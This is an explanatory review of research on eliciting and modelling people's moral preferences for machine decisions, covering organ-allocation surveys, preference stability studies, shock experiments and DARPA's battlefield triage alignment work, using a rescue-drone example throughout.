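Keswani and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating people whose true weights they knew. Each simulated person answered between 5 and 50 questions about cases with 3 to 15 features. The researchers checked how often the fitted weights predicted the person's choices in 1,000 new pairs, and averaged the results over 50 simulated people. When preferences were stable, free of noise and a weighted sum of the features, both kinds of active learning beat random questions every time. The researchers also ran simulations that violated these assumptions.

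| What changed | When active learning did better | When it did no better, or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences shifted partway through | Five features, especially after an early shift (Bayesian) | Ten features and a shift after 20 or 30 questions |
| The person used if-then rules | Many features, and only slightly (Bayesian) | Few features |
| The weight of one feature depended on another | Few such links | Many such links |
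| The person used features the program couldn't see | Few hidden features | Many hidden features |
| Random error in the final answer | At all noise levels (Bayesian), or when the error was small (version space) | Large errors (version space) |
| Random variation in the weights themselves | Very small variation | Nearly every level tested |

The shifts included dropping all but the most important feature, starting to use previously ignored features, and switching to entirely new weights. After a complete switch with ten features, both active methods did about as well as random questions or worse. They had used their first questions to make fine distinctions between weights the person no longer held, whereas the random questions weren't tailored to those weights.

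The two noise results show that the source of inconsistency matters. The Bayesian method can handle a medic who has settled weights but sometimes presses the wrong button, but it is much harder to learn from one who weighs children differently each time, and choosing the questions carefully hardly helps.

The first row is the most worrying for rescue. Most volunteers have never thought about whom a drone should save, so they may well form their views while answering, and a realistic rescue case has many features. People in a study of kidney allocation changed their weights from one day to the next. Keswani and his co-authors suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight. That would help if views settle early, but someone has to know roughly when they settle.

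These simulated people were simple, and the only evidence here from real people is more encouraging. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, asked 193 online workers to compare policies for giving scarce critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. Each worker answered one set of questions chosen by an active method and one set chosen at random, with unrelated questions in between to clear their memory. Half the workers got the random set first. The program used each set of answers to recommend a policy, and the worker then chose between the two. The active method did 21% better than random questions at recommending the policy workers preferred.

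This method had an easier task than the ones in the simulations. It only had to find a good policy on a fixed list, and rough weights are enough for that if they rank the right policy first. A drone needs weights that also work for fires that aren't on any list. Still, the result is a reason not to abandon active learning based on simulations alone.

### What a value means and how much it matters

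So far, the features have been plain facts, such as the number of survivors or children. People also talk about values such as professionalism, which a program can't count in a drone photograph. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the task in two. The program first learns what each value means in a particular setting, which the paper calls grounding. It then learns how much weight each person gives to each value, which the paper calls the person's value system.

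One of their two test cases is a simulated fire in a high-rise building. Its two values are professionalism, which means following good firefighting practice, and "proximity", or saving as many lives as possible, almost regardless of other consequences. Evacuating people always serves proximity, but it may be unprofessional when the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building.

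The program learns what each value means by comparing pairs of 50-step action sequences on one value at a time. For each pair, it receives a number for how much more professional, for example, one sequence is than the other. It fits a neural network to these numbers with the Bradley–Terry formula. It learns a person's weights by applying inverse reinforcement learning to the person's behaviour. After 10,000 comparisons per value, the program recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within about 0.002 and predicted more than 99% of their preferences between random pairs of action sequences.

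The second test case, choosing routes through part of Shanghai's road network, went less well. Its values were sustainability (low fuel use), comfort, and efficiency (short travel time), and roads that save fuel often save time too. The table shows the worst result for one simulated driver.

| Value | True weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | 0 | 0.15 |
| Comfort | 0.33 | 0.41 |
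| Efficiency | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The program wrongly inferred that the driver cared about the environment. It still predicted 95% of the driver's preferences, because different weights can explain the same choices when two values usually favour the same option. The same could happen in rescue. If the buildings with children in the training cases also tend to be the easiest to reach, the medic's choices won't show whether the medic favours children or short flights. A mistake about this would become apparent only when a child was in a building that was hard to reach.

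Separating meaning from weight makes a model easier to question. If a drone stays out of a building, an inspector can check whether the model defined professionalism wrongly or gave it too much weight. But the method assumes that everyone involved defines each value in roughly the same way, and the researchers admit that this assumption fails in some societies. Two firefighters may care equally about professionalism but disagree about whether entering a building without full equipment is unprofessional. The program would record this as a difference in how much they care.

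The tests also had advantages that a real project wouldn't have. The participants were all simulated and followed their values consistently. The program saw how often each one would take every action in every situation, whereas a real program would have only a sample of behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real sequences of decisions.

### Asking about results instead of patients

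Most studies ask people to choose between patients, as in the two-building example. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends. People know what they want from a transplant system, such as more years of life and fewer deaths on the waiting list, but may not know which choices between patients would achieve it. The researchers therefore asked people to compare a system's overall results and used a program to find the decisions that would produce them.

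Each question showed two possible sets of yearly results for heart transplants in the US. In one example, the second option gave 0.7 more years of life per donated heart and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 95 fewer transplants within a year of listing and 55 fewer transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients. Participants could choose either option or say the choice was too close to call.

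The program selected questions in two phases. In the first, each answer eliminated the weights that contradicted it, much as in version-space learning. In the second, the program worked through a list of millions of candidate weights and discarded those the answers ruled out, until one was left. If a person's answers are consistent and fit a weighted sum, the procedure is certain to end close to the true weights. In simulations with six features, 250 random questions were not enough to reach the required precision.

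Twenty-six people from academic communities finished the survey, after about 40 questions each. Another 22 gave up, after 8 questions on average. The finishers' average weights, scaled to add up to 1, were:

| Result | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donated heart | 0.37 |
| One-year survival of people still waiting | 0.28 |
| Share of patients who get a heart within a year | 0.12 |
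| Transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 |
| Short transport distance | 0.04 |

To check each person's weights, the researchers asked ten more questions, chosen at random. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding ties. That is well above chance, but about one in five predictions of a clear choice was still wrong. The people who gave up might have been harder to predict, since someone with firm views probably finds 40 questions easier to finish.

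The study also tested whether language models could predict answers better than the weighted sum if they were given people's reasons. For the 13 participants who had explained at least one choice, the weighted sum predicted 82.3% of answers correctly and the best language-model method 79.2%. That is a difference of four answers out of 130, too few to show which is better. Two of the three language models were also small. Still, the result suggests that a simple formula captured most of what could be learned from these people.

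Finally, the researchers trained a program to allocate hearts according to the average weights and ran it on real patient records from April to December 2019. They compared its score with the best score possible if it had known in advance which hearts and patients would arrive.

| Policy | Years gained per heart | Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | Share of best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
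| Current US rules | 4.53 | 58.8% | 66% |
| Always choose the patient who would gain most years | 10.21 | 60.8% | 92% |
| Policy trained on the survey weights | 10.10 | 66.2% | 95% |

The jump from 66% to 95% makes the survey look more important than it was. A policy that ignores five of the six results and maximises only years of life reaches 92%. The survey weights account for the last three percentage points, mostly through more transplants for disadvantaged patients. The score also comes from the same weights that the program learned to maximise, so the current rules were bound to look worse. The years gained are estimates from a statistical model, since nobody can observe how a patient would have fared with a different heart.

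A rescue service could use the same method by asking people to compare a year's results from a fleet of drones, such as total survivors, the number of children among them and the survival rate in remote villages. People might answer more calmly because they wouldn't have to imagine a burning building. But yearly totals don't show how the drones achieved them. Someone who believes a drone must never abandon a victim it was sent to save can't express that by choosing between totals, and may approve a year's results that include many abandoned victims.

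### Two raters and 200 collisions

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) trained a program for driverless cars on human judgments and then compared it with a written rule. The study used 200 scenarios in which a car can't brake in time and must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two college raters with no training in ethics judged which of two outcomes was more ethical. A neural network used the Bradley–Terry model to learn from these comparisons how to score actions. A second network learned to drive, with 70% of its reward based on those scores and 30% on fixed safety rules.

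The program chose the action that would injure the fewest pedestrians in only 42.5% of test scenarios. When the researchers removed the human judgments and trained it directly on the rewards built into the simulation, the figure peaked at 90.3%. The program also easily learned a version in which the correct answer was always to stay on course, and the researchers concluded that the training software worked.

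Mbrice and colleagues say the gap arose because the raters rewarded inaction and self-sacrifice over steering harm towards fewer people, and the program accurately learned this preference. Their explanation is plausible, since people often judge harmful actions more severely than harmful inaction. If they are right, the 42.5% figure isn't a failure of preference learning, because the raters never agreed to minimise casualties.

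This explanation doesn't fit well with the program's failure to ever swerve left, although it did swerve right and swerving left would have minimised casualties in half of the 200 scenarios. Hardly anyone thinks that swerving left is morally worse than swerving right, so the program had probably failed to learn part of the task, unless the scenarios tended to put the self-sacrificing option on the right. The researchers' training curves are also evidence of this, since the scoring network went on to fit noise in the raters' answers while the program's real performance declined.

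The researchers acknowledge that with only two raters, they cannot separate a common human tendency from the habits of two individuals. They also report no test of whether the scoring network could predict the raters' choices. Holding back some of those choices and checking the predictions against them, as the heart study did, would have shown whether the network had learned the raters' preferences.

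## Whether the answers show what a person values

A builder who fits a model to a medic's answers and lets it guide a drone relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The medic has moral preferences about whom the drone should save.
2. The medic's answers express those preferences.
3. The model captures them.
4. The medic would stand by them in a real rescue.

If any of these is false, the drone may follow a passing mood or a quirk of the survey instead of the medic's values. Most of the evidence comes from studies of kidney allocation, in which researchers describe two patients and ask who should get the only available kidney. As with the two burning buildings, someone loses out whatever the answer.

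### Asking the same question again

Someone with a settled preference should give the same answer each time they face the same question. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two studies with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, six of which appeared every time. To hide the repetition, the researchers swapped the patients' places on the screen and shuffled the order of their features. Three of the repeated questions were meant to be easy, with nearly everyone favouring the same patient, and three were meant to be hard. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger version with up to three days between sessions.

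| | Boerstler, study one | Boerstler, study two | *Moral Change or Noise?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 19 | 52 | 404 |
| Sessions per person | Up to 10 | Up to 10 | 3 to 5 |
| Features per patient | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Showings of each repeated question | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | 6 to 10 |
| Answers that went against the person's own usual choice | About 1% (easy), 5–10% (hard) | Under 1% to 1% (easy), 12–14% (hard) | 6–20%, depending on the question |

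Someone who answered every question by coin toss would go against their own usual choice about 34–41% of the time, not 50%, because the usual choice accounts for at least half the answers by definition. A rate of 20% is therefore about halfway between perfect consistency and coin-tossing.

Haste doesn't seem to be why people changed their answers. In Boerstler's second study, the median answer to a repeated question took six seconds, but answers that took nine seconds or more were no more stable than the rest. People also took longer when they went against their usual choice, 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one hard question. Accidental selections don't explain the changes either, since people had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time.

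The closeness of the choice better predicted whether a person's answer would change. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and used it to score both patients. On the hard questions, people changed their answers more often when the two scores were closer. The larger study found the same pattern.

Under that model, the medic choosing between the two burning buildings would pick B 29% of the time even with fixed weights. People can therefore change their answers to close questions while their weights stay the same, and they rarely changed their answers to easy ones. This partly supports the claim that people have moral preferences. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that a decision-maker may be indifferent between two kidney patients when the patients themselves care who is chosen. Active learning also selects close questions, so a program would learn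 how much weight people give to a child's presence mainly from the answers they are least likely to repeat.

The study probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others. The researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In study two, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%, a gap of only about six points. However, the researchers also simulated a person who always followed one fixed rule, and even those session models agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. About half of the disagreement between one person's session models therefore comes from fitting each model to just 60 answers. The models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, so this problem reduced their agreement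 less.

### A change of mind or noise

A considered change of mind is one that a person makes for a reason and still accepts on reflection. Noise is variation without such a reason, for example from tiredness or distraction. A program has to treat the two differently, even though they can produce the same recorded answers.

Suppose a medic's answers in one session fit a weight of 0.3 for a child's presence, and answers a week later fit a weight of 1.5. The drone chooses building B over building A only if the weight is above 1.2, so it would go to A using the first weight and to B using the second.

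| Why the weight moved | Medic's real weight now | What the program should do | Where the drone goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around a steady 0.9 | 0.9 | Average the sessions | A |
| A considered change | 1.5 | Use the later session | B |

Averaging a medic's answers across sessions after the medic has deliberately changed their mind gives the program a weight the medic never held. But if the answers differ only because of noise, using the latest session makes the drone's destination depend on the day the medic last took the survey.

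Noise makes a person's answers differ by about the same amount whether two sessions are one day apart or ten, while a lasting change in their moral preferences makes answers from distant sessions differ more. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, disagreement grew with the time between sessions, but the correlation was only 0.12. This suggests most of the variation was noise, although large differences between people could be hiding a stronger trend in some of them.

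The researchers looked for such people by splitting the participants at the median on two measures: how often their repeated answers changed, and how much their session models disagreed. On both measures, 147 people were in the stable half and 153 in the unstable half. When they trained a model on each person's answers and tested it on answers they had held back, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. A language model trained on everyone's answers did worse overall, and its error rate was 5 percentage points higher for the unstable group.

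In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as the number of questions since training grew, as a lasting change would cause them to. The study reports that these people's feature weights moved further with every session, but that is weaker evidence because the measure is a running total of all movements and can only rise.

The people with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case their later answers are the better guide to their values. Or they may have grown tired of reading eight facts about each patient, in which case their earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a record of choices isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because it doesn't include people's reasons.

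### When people would rather toss a coin

Most surveys make people choose, so they record a preference even for someone who is undecided. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney, and let only one group answer "flip a coin". In the table, the majority patient is the one who received more votes on that question.

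| Group | Majority patient | Minority patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose (60 people) | 83% | 17% | Not offered |
| Could toss a coin (62 people) | 62% | 8% | 30% |

If the coin-tossers had no leaning, forcing them to choose would have split their answers evenly, and the minority patients would have received about 23% of the forced choices, but they received 17%. Assuming the two groups were alike, about seven in ten undecided answers leaned towards the majority patient. So people often had a leaning but preferred not to let it decide who got the kidney.

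In one example from the paper, two patients who need a kidney are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but when they could toss a coin instead, most did. A program trained on the forced answers would learn that one drink a week should decide who lives. Similarly, a rescue drone might learn to always choose a 40-year-old over a 41-year-old, although most people would think the difference too small to count.

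People may choose the coin because the patients seem too similar, because both seem to deserve the kidney, or because they don't want to play God. In a second experiment, McElfresh and colleagues turned several such reasons into formulas and fitted them to the answers of 106 people who had chosen the coin at least once. The "too similar" formula predicted best for 29 people and the "both deserve it" formula for 22. For another 30, a neural network predicted best, but it doesn't show why they chose the coin. Each fit used only 20 answers, so these labels are uncertain for any one person.

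When a medic declines to choose between two victims, the drone's builder needs to know why. If the victims seem equally deserving to the medic, the drone can follow that judgment by choosing at random. A medic who refuses to take responsibility is asking for someone else to decide, and one who lacks information may want the drone to look again before it chooses.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used the answers from that second experiment to test how well programs predict people's choices. They trained the programs on each participant's first 30 answers and tested them on the last ten. The best program predicted 78% of the forced choices, but only 67% of the answers when people could toss a coin. Accuracy fell partly because guessing among three options is harder than guessing between two.

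Language models trained on these answers did learn to toss coins, but more than 60% of their tosses came in cases where the participant had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the participant had chosen the coin. One reason is that the models received a description of the patients but not of the participant, so they made the same prediction for everyone who saw the same patients. Disagreement between participants therefore counts as error in the scores, and a model of each individual might do better.

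Before this training, language models from 2024 and 2025 rarely tossed the coin. Their answers usually matched the human majority's on easy questions but often differed on hard ones. A builder who used one of these models instead of human volunteers would lose most of the hesitation and some of the priorities in people's answers.

### Reasons the formula leaves out

To find out how people reach their answers, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people in the United States. Participants imagined that they were on a hospital committee, said which facts about patients should count, and explained their choices in three comparisons. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a plain weighted sum can't represent:

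- Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average.
- Two thought dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was.
- One ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because the difference in expected years of life was larger.
- One gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other ways.

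The two-stage models of Cousins and his co-authors can represent many of these rules. Another reply is that a formula doesn't have to copy someone's reasoning as long as it predicts their choices, though it can't predict them perfectly. On the hard questions in Boerstler's second study, even a formula that always predicted a person's usual choice would have been right only 86–88% of the time.

The second reply works as long as new cases resemble the old ones. But people can give the same answer for different reasons and then disagree when the facts change, as with the airport in the Southampton game. Some participants counted smoking and drinking against patients because these habits might damage the new kidney, others because they blamed the patients for their illness. Both groups could get the same negative weight in a survey, but only the second would still hold the habit against a patient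 who had quit for good.

### From a survey to a real emergency

People who answer calmly at a screen might choose differently with someone's pain or life at stake. Researchers can't endanger lives to test this, so the closest experiments use electric shocks. Bostyn describes one in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Participants first answered imaginary dilemmas. Two weeks later, they sat in a laboratory with three volunteers, two of whom were about to receive a painful but safe shock. A participant could let this happen or walk over to the third volunteer and press a button to redirect the shock to that person.

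*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* involved 794 participants and found that their answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted their real choices. Bostyn later called the link "only very modest". In an earlier experiment, Bostyn (2018) had people choose between letting five mice receive a very painful shock and delivering it to one mouse instead. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, people paid more attention to outcomes and less to absolute principles when the situation was real.

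Money can widen the gap between hypothetical and real choices. FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, found that people were more willing to hurt someone for profit when the choice was real than when it was imagined. This finding matters less for rescue surveys, because a volunteer who sets a drone's priorities normally has nothing to gain from them.

Imagined and real choices can be weakly linked even when people hold the same values in both settings. A review, *Beyond Trolleyology*, calls the evidence "rather mixed" and points out that many studies measured only one imagined choice and one real choice. If people often answer the same question differently, those two choices will match poorly for that reason alone.

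Real behaviour is also not necessarily a better guide to what a person values. A medic who freezes, or runs to the person screaming loudest, may regret it the next day. Builders need to know whether the medic would still endorse the survey answers after facing a real emergency, and the shock experiments didn't test this directly. Virtual-reality checks, such as those run with battlefield medics, resemble rescue more closely, but they still put nobody in danger.

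### Who has already been helped

In the shock study, participants watched the volunteers receive the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. One explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." Bostyn reports that the first choice did not predict the second. About two-thirds of participants repeated their choice, but unrelated choices would match that often if about four in five people picked the more popular option in each round.

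Someone who wants to share out the harm has to switch, so the switchers may be following a principle even though their answers look inconsistent. The same could happen in rescue. If a drone has already made five flights to one village and none to another, a volunteer who favoured the first village in a survey might want the sixth flight to go to the second.

Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, tried to model such shifts. They asked 33 online workers to imagine an epidemic with a limited supply of a cure. Each of 20 questions showed two plans for the next three rounds of distribution, along with how many people in each of six groups would be cured, die or remain at risk. The groups included the elderly, caregivers and essential workers, and one person could belong to several. The researchers scored each situation with this formula:

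score = sum over groups of (weight of the group × the smaller of the share already cured and the group's cap)

The cap is the share of a group that the participant thinks is enough to cure. Suppose caregivers have a weight of 3 and a cap of 0.4, and the elderly have a weight of 2 and a cap of 0.8. Caregivers come first until 40% of them are cured. After that, curing more caregivers adds nothing, so the elderly come first.

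On average, participants first put caregivers ahead, then gave more priority to the elderly and to people who had followed public-health advice. The researchers also report that each further cure in a group counted for less as more of its members were cured. But the formula allows the benefit of further cures to shrink and not to grow, so noisy answers would produce some of the same pattern. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, and they largely matched the preferences the program had inferred. The researchers made this comparison themselves, and they say the sample was too small to establish statistical significance.

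Chen and colleagues also mention a real case from Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans. Staff couldn't evacuate everyone after a storm wrecked the hospital, and within days they moved from putting the most vulnerable patients first to seeking the greatest overall benefit.

Builders can deal with some of this by including past rescues in each question. A volunteer's answers may then turn out to be consistent. But the number of possible histories is enormous, and a two-building survey that leaves them out measures only what people want for the first flight.

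### Repairing the answers

Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions on different days when the stakes are high. Repetition shows which answers are firm, but many people drop out. In the larger kidney study, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 132 completed all five sessions. Those who stay may also be more patient or more consistent than those who leave. A rescue service could reduce the burden by repeating only the questions where the choice is close.

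Discussing preferences can change them. Four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their minds about whether a feature mattered, often while explaining their reasons. One first said that working hours were irrelevant, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Such changes may come from careful thought or from talking to an interviewer who keeps asking for reasons. Asking the same people again a week later, without prompting, would help show which.

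Written or spoken reasons help distinguish a change of mind from a slip, and they show thresholds that a record of choices doesn't. But the people in the interviews could say only which features mattered more, not give exact weights, and many confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. In the heart-transplant study, a language model given people's reasons didn't predict better than a simple weighted sum. Reasons may help people check a model more than they improve its predictions.

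### Whether a corrected preference is still the person's own

A more ambitious remedy is to correct the answers for ignorance or bias to find a person's idealised preference, which is what they would prefer if they knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free of prejudice. Some people want this help. Three participants in the kidney interviews thought they were biased, for example towards patients with children because they were parents themselves, and imagined that an AI system could be more objective.

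Correcting a factual mistake is the easiest kind of correction to defend. Suppose a volunteer sends the drone to building B only because they wrongly believe that the people in building A can wait another hour. The builder can tell the volunteer how long the people in A can actually wait and ask again. If the volunteer switches to A, their preference has changed, but they still value saving whoever would otherwise die.

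A bias that people recognise in themselves is harder to correct. If a parent asks the builder to remove their preference for victims with children, the corrected preference can reasonably be called the parent's own, because the parent rejects the original by their own standard. But someone has to decide how much of the preference to remove. One person in the interviews argued that a life that supports other lives deserves a little more weight. A parent may hold that view as a considered principle as well as feeling a personal sympathy, and setting the weight to zero would remove the influence of both.

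The builder could show people the corrected decision, explain the change and let them reject it. Their approval would be some evidence that the correction was right, but the explanation could also sway them. Boerstler and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's judgments about who should receive a kidney varied with the kind of feedback and its source. Reflection may not lead to a single answer either, because a volunteer's final view might depend on whether they hear the case for treating everyone equally before or after the case for saving the most years of life.

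People defend some of their biases. Suppose a volunteer who knows all the relevant facts still wants the drone to reach prisoners last after a long discussion. The builder may have good grounds for refusing to let the drone act on this preference. But a model that deletes it no longer represents what the volunteer values, even if the builder calls the result "what the volunteer would want on reflection". It would be more honest to record the preference as it is and overrule it with an openly stated rule, so that anyone who objects knows the builder made the decision.

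## Following one supervisor: the battlefield triage experiments

A rescue machine could learn the preferences of the person it works for. This is convenient because the builders have only one person's answers to model and the supervisor can more easily predict what the machine will do, but it leaves open whether that person has the best moral claim. The most developed attempt is In the Moment, a programme that DARPA announced in March 2022. Its researchers measure how an individual medic makes hard triage decisions, set software to decide similarly, and test whether the medic would hand decisions over to it.

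### Decisions without an answer key

Engineers usually test a program by comparing its answers with the correct ones. This works for much of driving, where signs and traffic rules settle what a car should do, but not when two experienced medics treat the same casualties in a different order. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes the programme's target as decisions on which trusted experts disagree, where there is no agreed right answer, time is short and values conflict. Matt Turek, who managed the programme, argued there that the military can't build one fixed attitude to risk into its machines, because commanders' intentions change with the situation.

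The programme took its evaluation method from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers collect many radiologists' outlines and check whether a program's outline falls within their range. DARPA wanted to compare a program's triage decisions with the range of human decisions in the same way. The analogy is weaker than it looks because an organ has a real edge, and the experts' outlines are evidence of where it lies. If half of a group of medics treat their own comrades first, we learn how medics behave but very little about whom they should treat first.

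Without an answer key, the researchers also needed a different measure of success. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to a program. DARPA planned to show triage professionals the decisions of a program matched to human attributes, a baseline program that had no information about those attributes, and a human medic. The professionals would say whom they would delegate to without knowing which was which. This is a sensible measure because a program can't help anyone if medics ignore it.

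According to DARPA (2023), Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology would measure the medics, Kitware and Parallax would build the decision programs, and CACI would run the evaluation. Most of the published results come from these companies and their partners.

### From a medic's choices to a score

A decision attribute is a measured tendency in how someone decides, such as favouring members of one's own unit. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how one group of researchers measured these attributes by writing triage scenarios with questions, called probes, that each tested one attribute. For example, a probe measuring how strongly a medic favours saving the most lives might ask the medic to choose between treating several moderately injured patients and treating one who is close to death. Each answer shows a higher or lower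 level of the attribute.

The researchers first gave the programs a single number to match. This squeezed the alignment scores, which measure how closely a program's decisions match a person's, into a range of about 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1, even for programs designed to match perfectly. They then switched to describing each medic by a distribution, which records how often the medic's answers fall at each level of the attribute. To compare a medic's distribution with a program's, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Like the measure that Bayesian active learning uses to pick questions, it subtracts the average uncertainty of the separate distributions from the uncertainty of the two pooled. Suppose a medic saves the larger group in 80% of cases. With only two possible answers, the divergence from three different machines would be:

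| Machine saves the larger group in | Divergence from the medic (0 = identical, 1 = no overlap) |
|---|---|
| 80% of cases | 0 |
| 50% of cases | 0.07 |
| 20% of cases | 0.28 |

A distribution doesn't record which answer went with which case. If the medic and the machine each save the larger group half the time, the divergence is 0 even if they disagree about every case. A low divergence therefore shows only that two decision-makers have the same general leaning. Before handing over a particular casualty, a medic would also want to know whether the machine is likely to agree with them about that case.

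The method also needs many answers from each person. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario, but they used about 12 in one study and six in the next, and filled the gaps with statistical smoothing. They also assume that a medic's attribute stays the same even if the medic starts with the patients most likely to survive and later turns to the most critical ones. This makes it hard to tell whether the attribute is stable or the medic has changed their mind.

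### Steering a language model with high and low prompts

Once researchers have a medic's profile, they need a program that can follow it. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tried using language models for this, without extra training, in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios, each with answers that showed a high or low level of an attribute.

| Attribute | What someone high in it tends to do | Scenarios |
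|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follows the rules even when this wastes time or effort | 3 |
| Fairness | Treats people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers predictable results, even if they are somewhat worse on average | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with the current patient instead of switching to a new one | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours patients who behaved well or weren't to blame for their injuries | 12 |
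| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people | 21 |

For each attribute, the researchers gave the model two prompts, or written instructions, one to decide like someone high in the attribute and the other to decide like someone low in it. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers collected five answers under each prompt and combined them by weighted voting. To get a decision high in fairness, they added a vote for each answer under the high prompt and subtracted one for each under the low prompt.

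Suppose the model has to choose between treating a friend and treating a stranger, and its answers are:

| | High-fairness prompt | Low-fairness prompt | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the friend | 3 | 5 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Treat the stranger | 2 | 0 | 2 − 0 = +2 |

A simple majority under the high-fairness prompt would pick the friend. But the model picked the friend even more often when told to be unfair, which suggests that it tended to favor the friend regardless of the prompt. Subtracting the second column removes some of that tendency, and the stranger is chosen instead.

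Hu and colleagues tested four small open models. In each table cell, the first figure is accuracy when the target was a high level of the attribute, and the second is accuracy for a low level.

| Model | No attribute prompt | Prompt only | Prompt and weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 60.6% / 39.4% | 58.3% / 38.6% | 46.5% / 48.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.5% / 45.5% | 73.0% / 64.2% | 80.5% / 84.9% |
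| Llama2-7B | 54.9% / 45.1% | 68.9% / 54.8% | 75.0% / 75.4% |
| Llama2-13B | 49.4% / 50.6% | 79.6% / 76.1% | 83.0% / 86.4% |

These models are years out of date, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest, though they do show that voting added about 20 points to Mistral's accuracy on low targets. Accuracy here means agreement with labels that the scenario writers assigned and other researchers reviewed. The writers designed the labels to be obvious, so a model could score 100% by recognising a trait from its description and acting it out. Deciding like a particular medic is harder, and the test didn't measure it because it used no medic's profile.

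### Scoring the options instead of choosing

Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, tested newer models on the same scenarios, without the voting. Bigger models did no better. One with 70 billion parameters was right 74.1% of the time, compared with 75.0% for one with 7 billion. Kaleido, a specialised model that judges whether an option supports or opposes a value, did best at 82.6%, though it got only half of the fairness tests right.

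In one example, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without an attribute prompt, the model treats the thief first because of the injuries. When prompted for high moral desert, it treats the other person first because that person has more "moral merit".

In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) moved the choice from the language model to a simple formula. The model reads five similar examples and scores every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, and the formula picks the option whose scores are closest to the target profile. Anyone can inspect the scores, and the model's own preferences have less influence on the result. When Adams and colleagues prompted models to choose directly, the models matched high targets better than low ones, probably because their training had rewarded helpful and moral answers. The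 scoring method did about equally well on both.

It was still not very accurate. Adams and colleagues tested it on everyday moral questions and on judging chatbot answers, where guessing would be right about half the time. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it was right on 58.9% of the moral questions and 68.4% of the chatbot answers, compared with 54.8% and 57.2% for direct prompting. Accuracy also tended to fall as the target included more attributes.

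The distance formula also handles moderate preferences poorly. Suppose a medic's target for favouring their own unit is 0.6, and the machine must choose between a comrade (score 1) and a stranger (score 0). The comrade is 0.4 from the target and the stranger 0.6, so the machine picks the comrade in every such case, although the medic only leans that way.

Moderate targets may be difficult for prompts too. A method that combines a prompt for the high level with one for the low level has no prompt for the middle. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) compared an older kind of AI with GPT-4 and GPT-5, both using weighted voting, on targets with low, medium and high tolerance for risk. Overall, they matched the targets about equally well, but the older AI was slightly better at the medium level.

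### Whether medics trust a machine that decides as they do

Cohn and colleagues ran the first proper test of the link between alignment and trust. They showed 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics the decisions of programs that put more or less weight on the number of lives saved and on patients' later quality of life. Alignment didn't significantly predict trust for either attribute.

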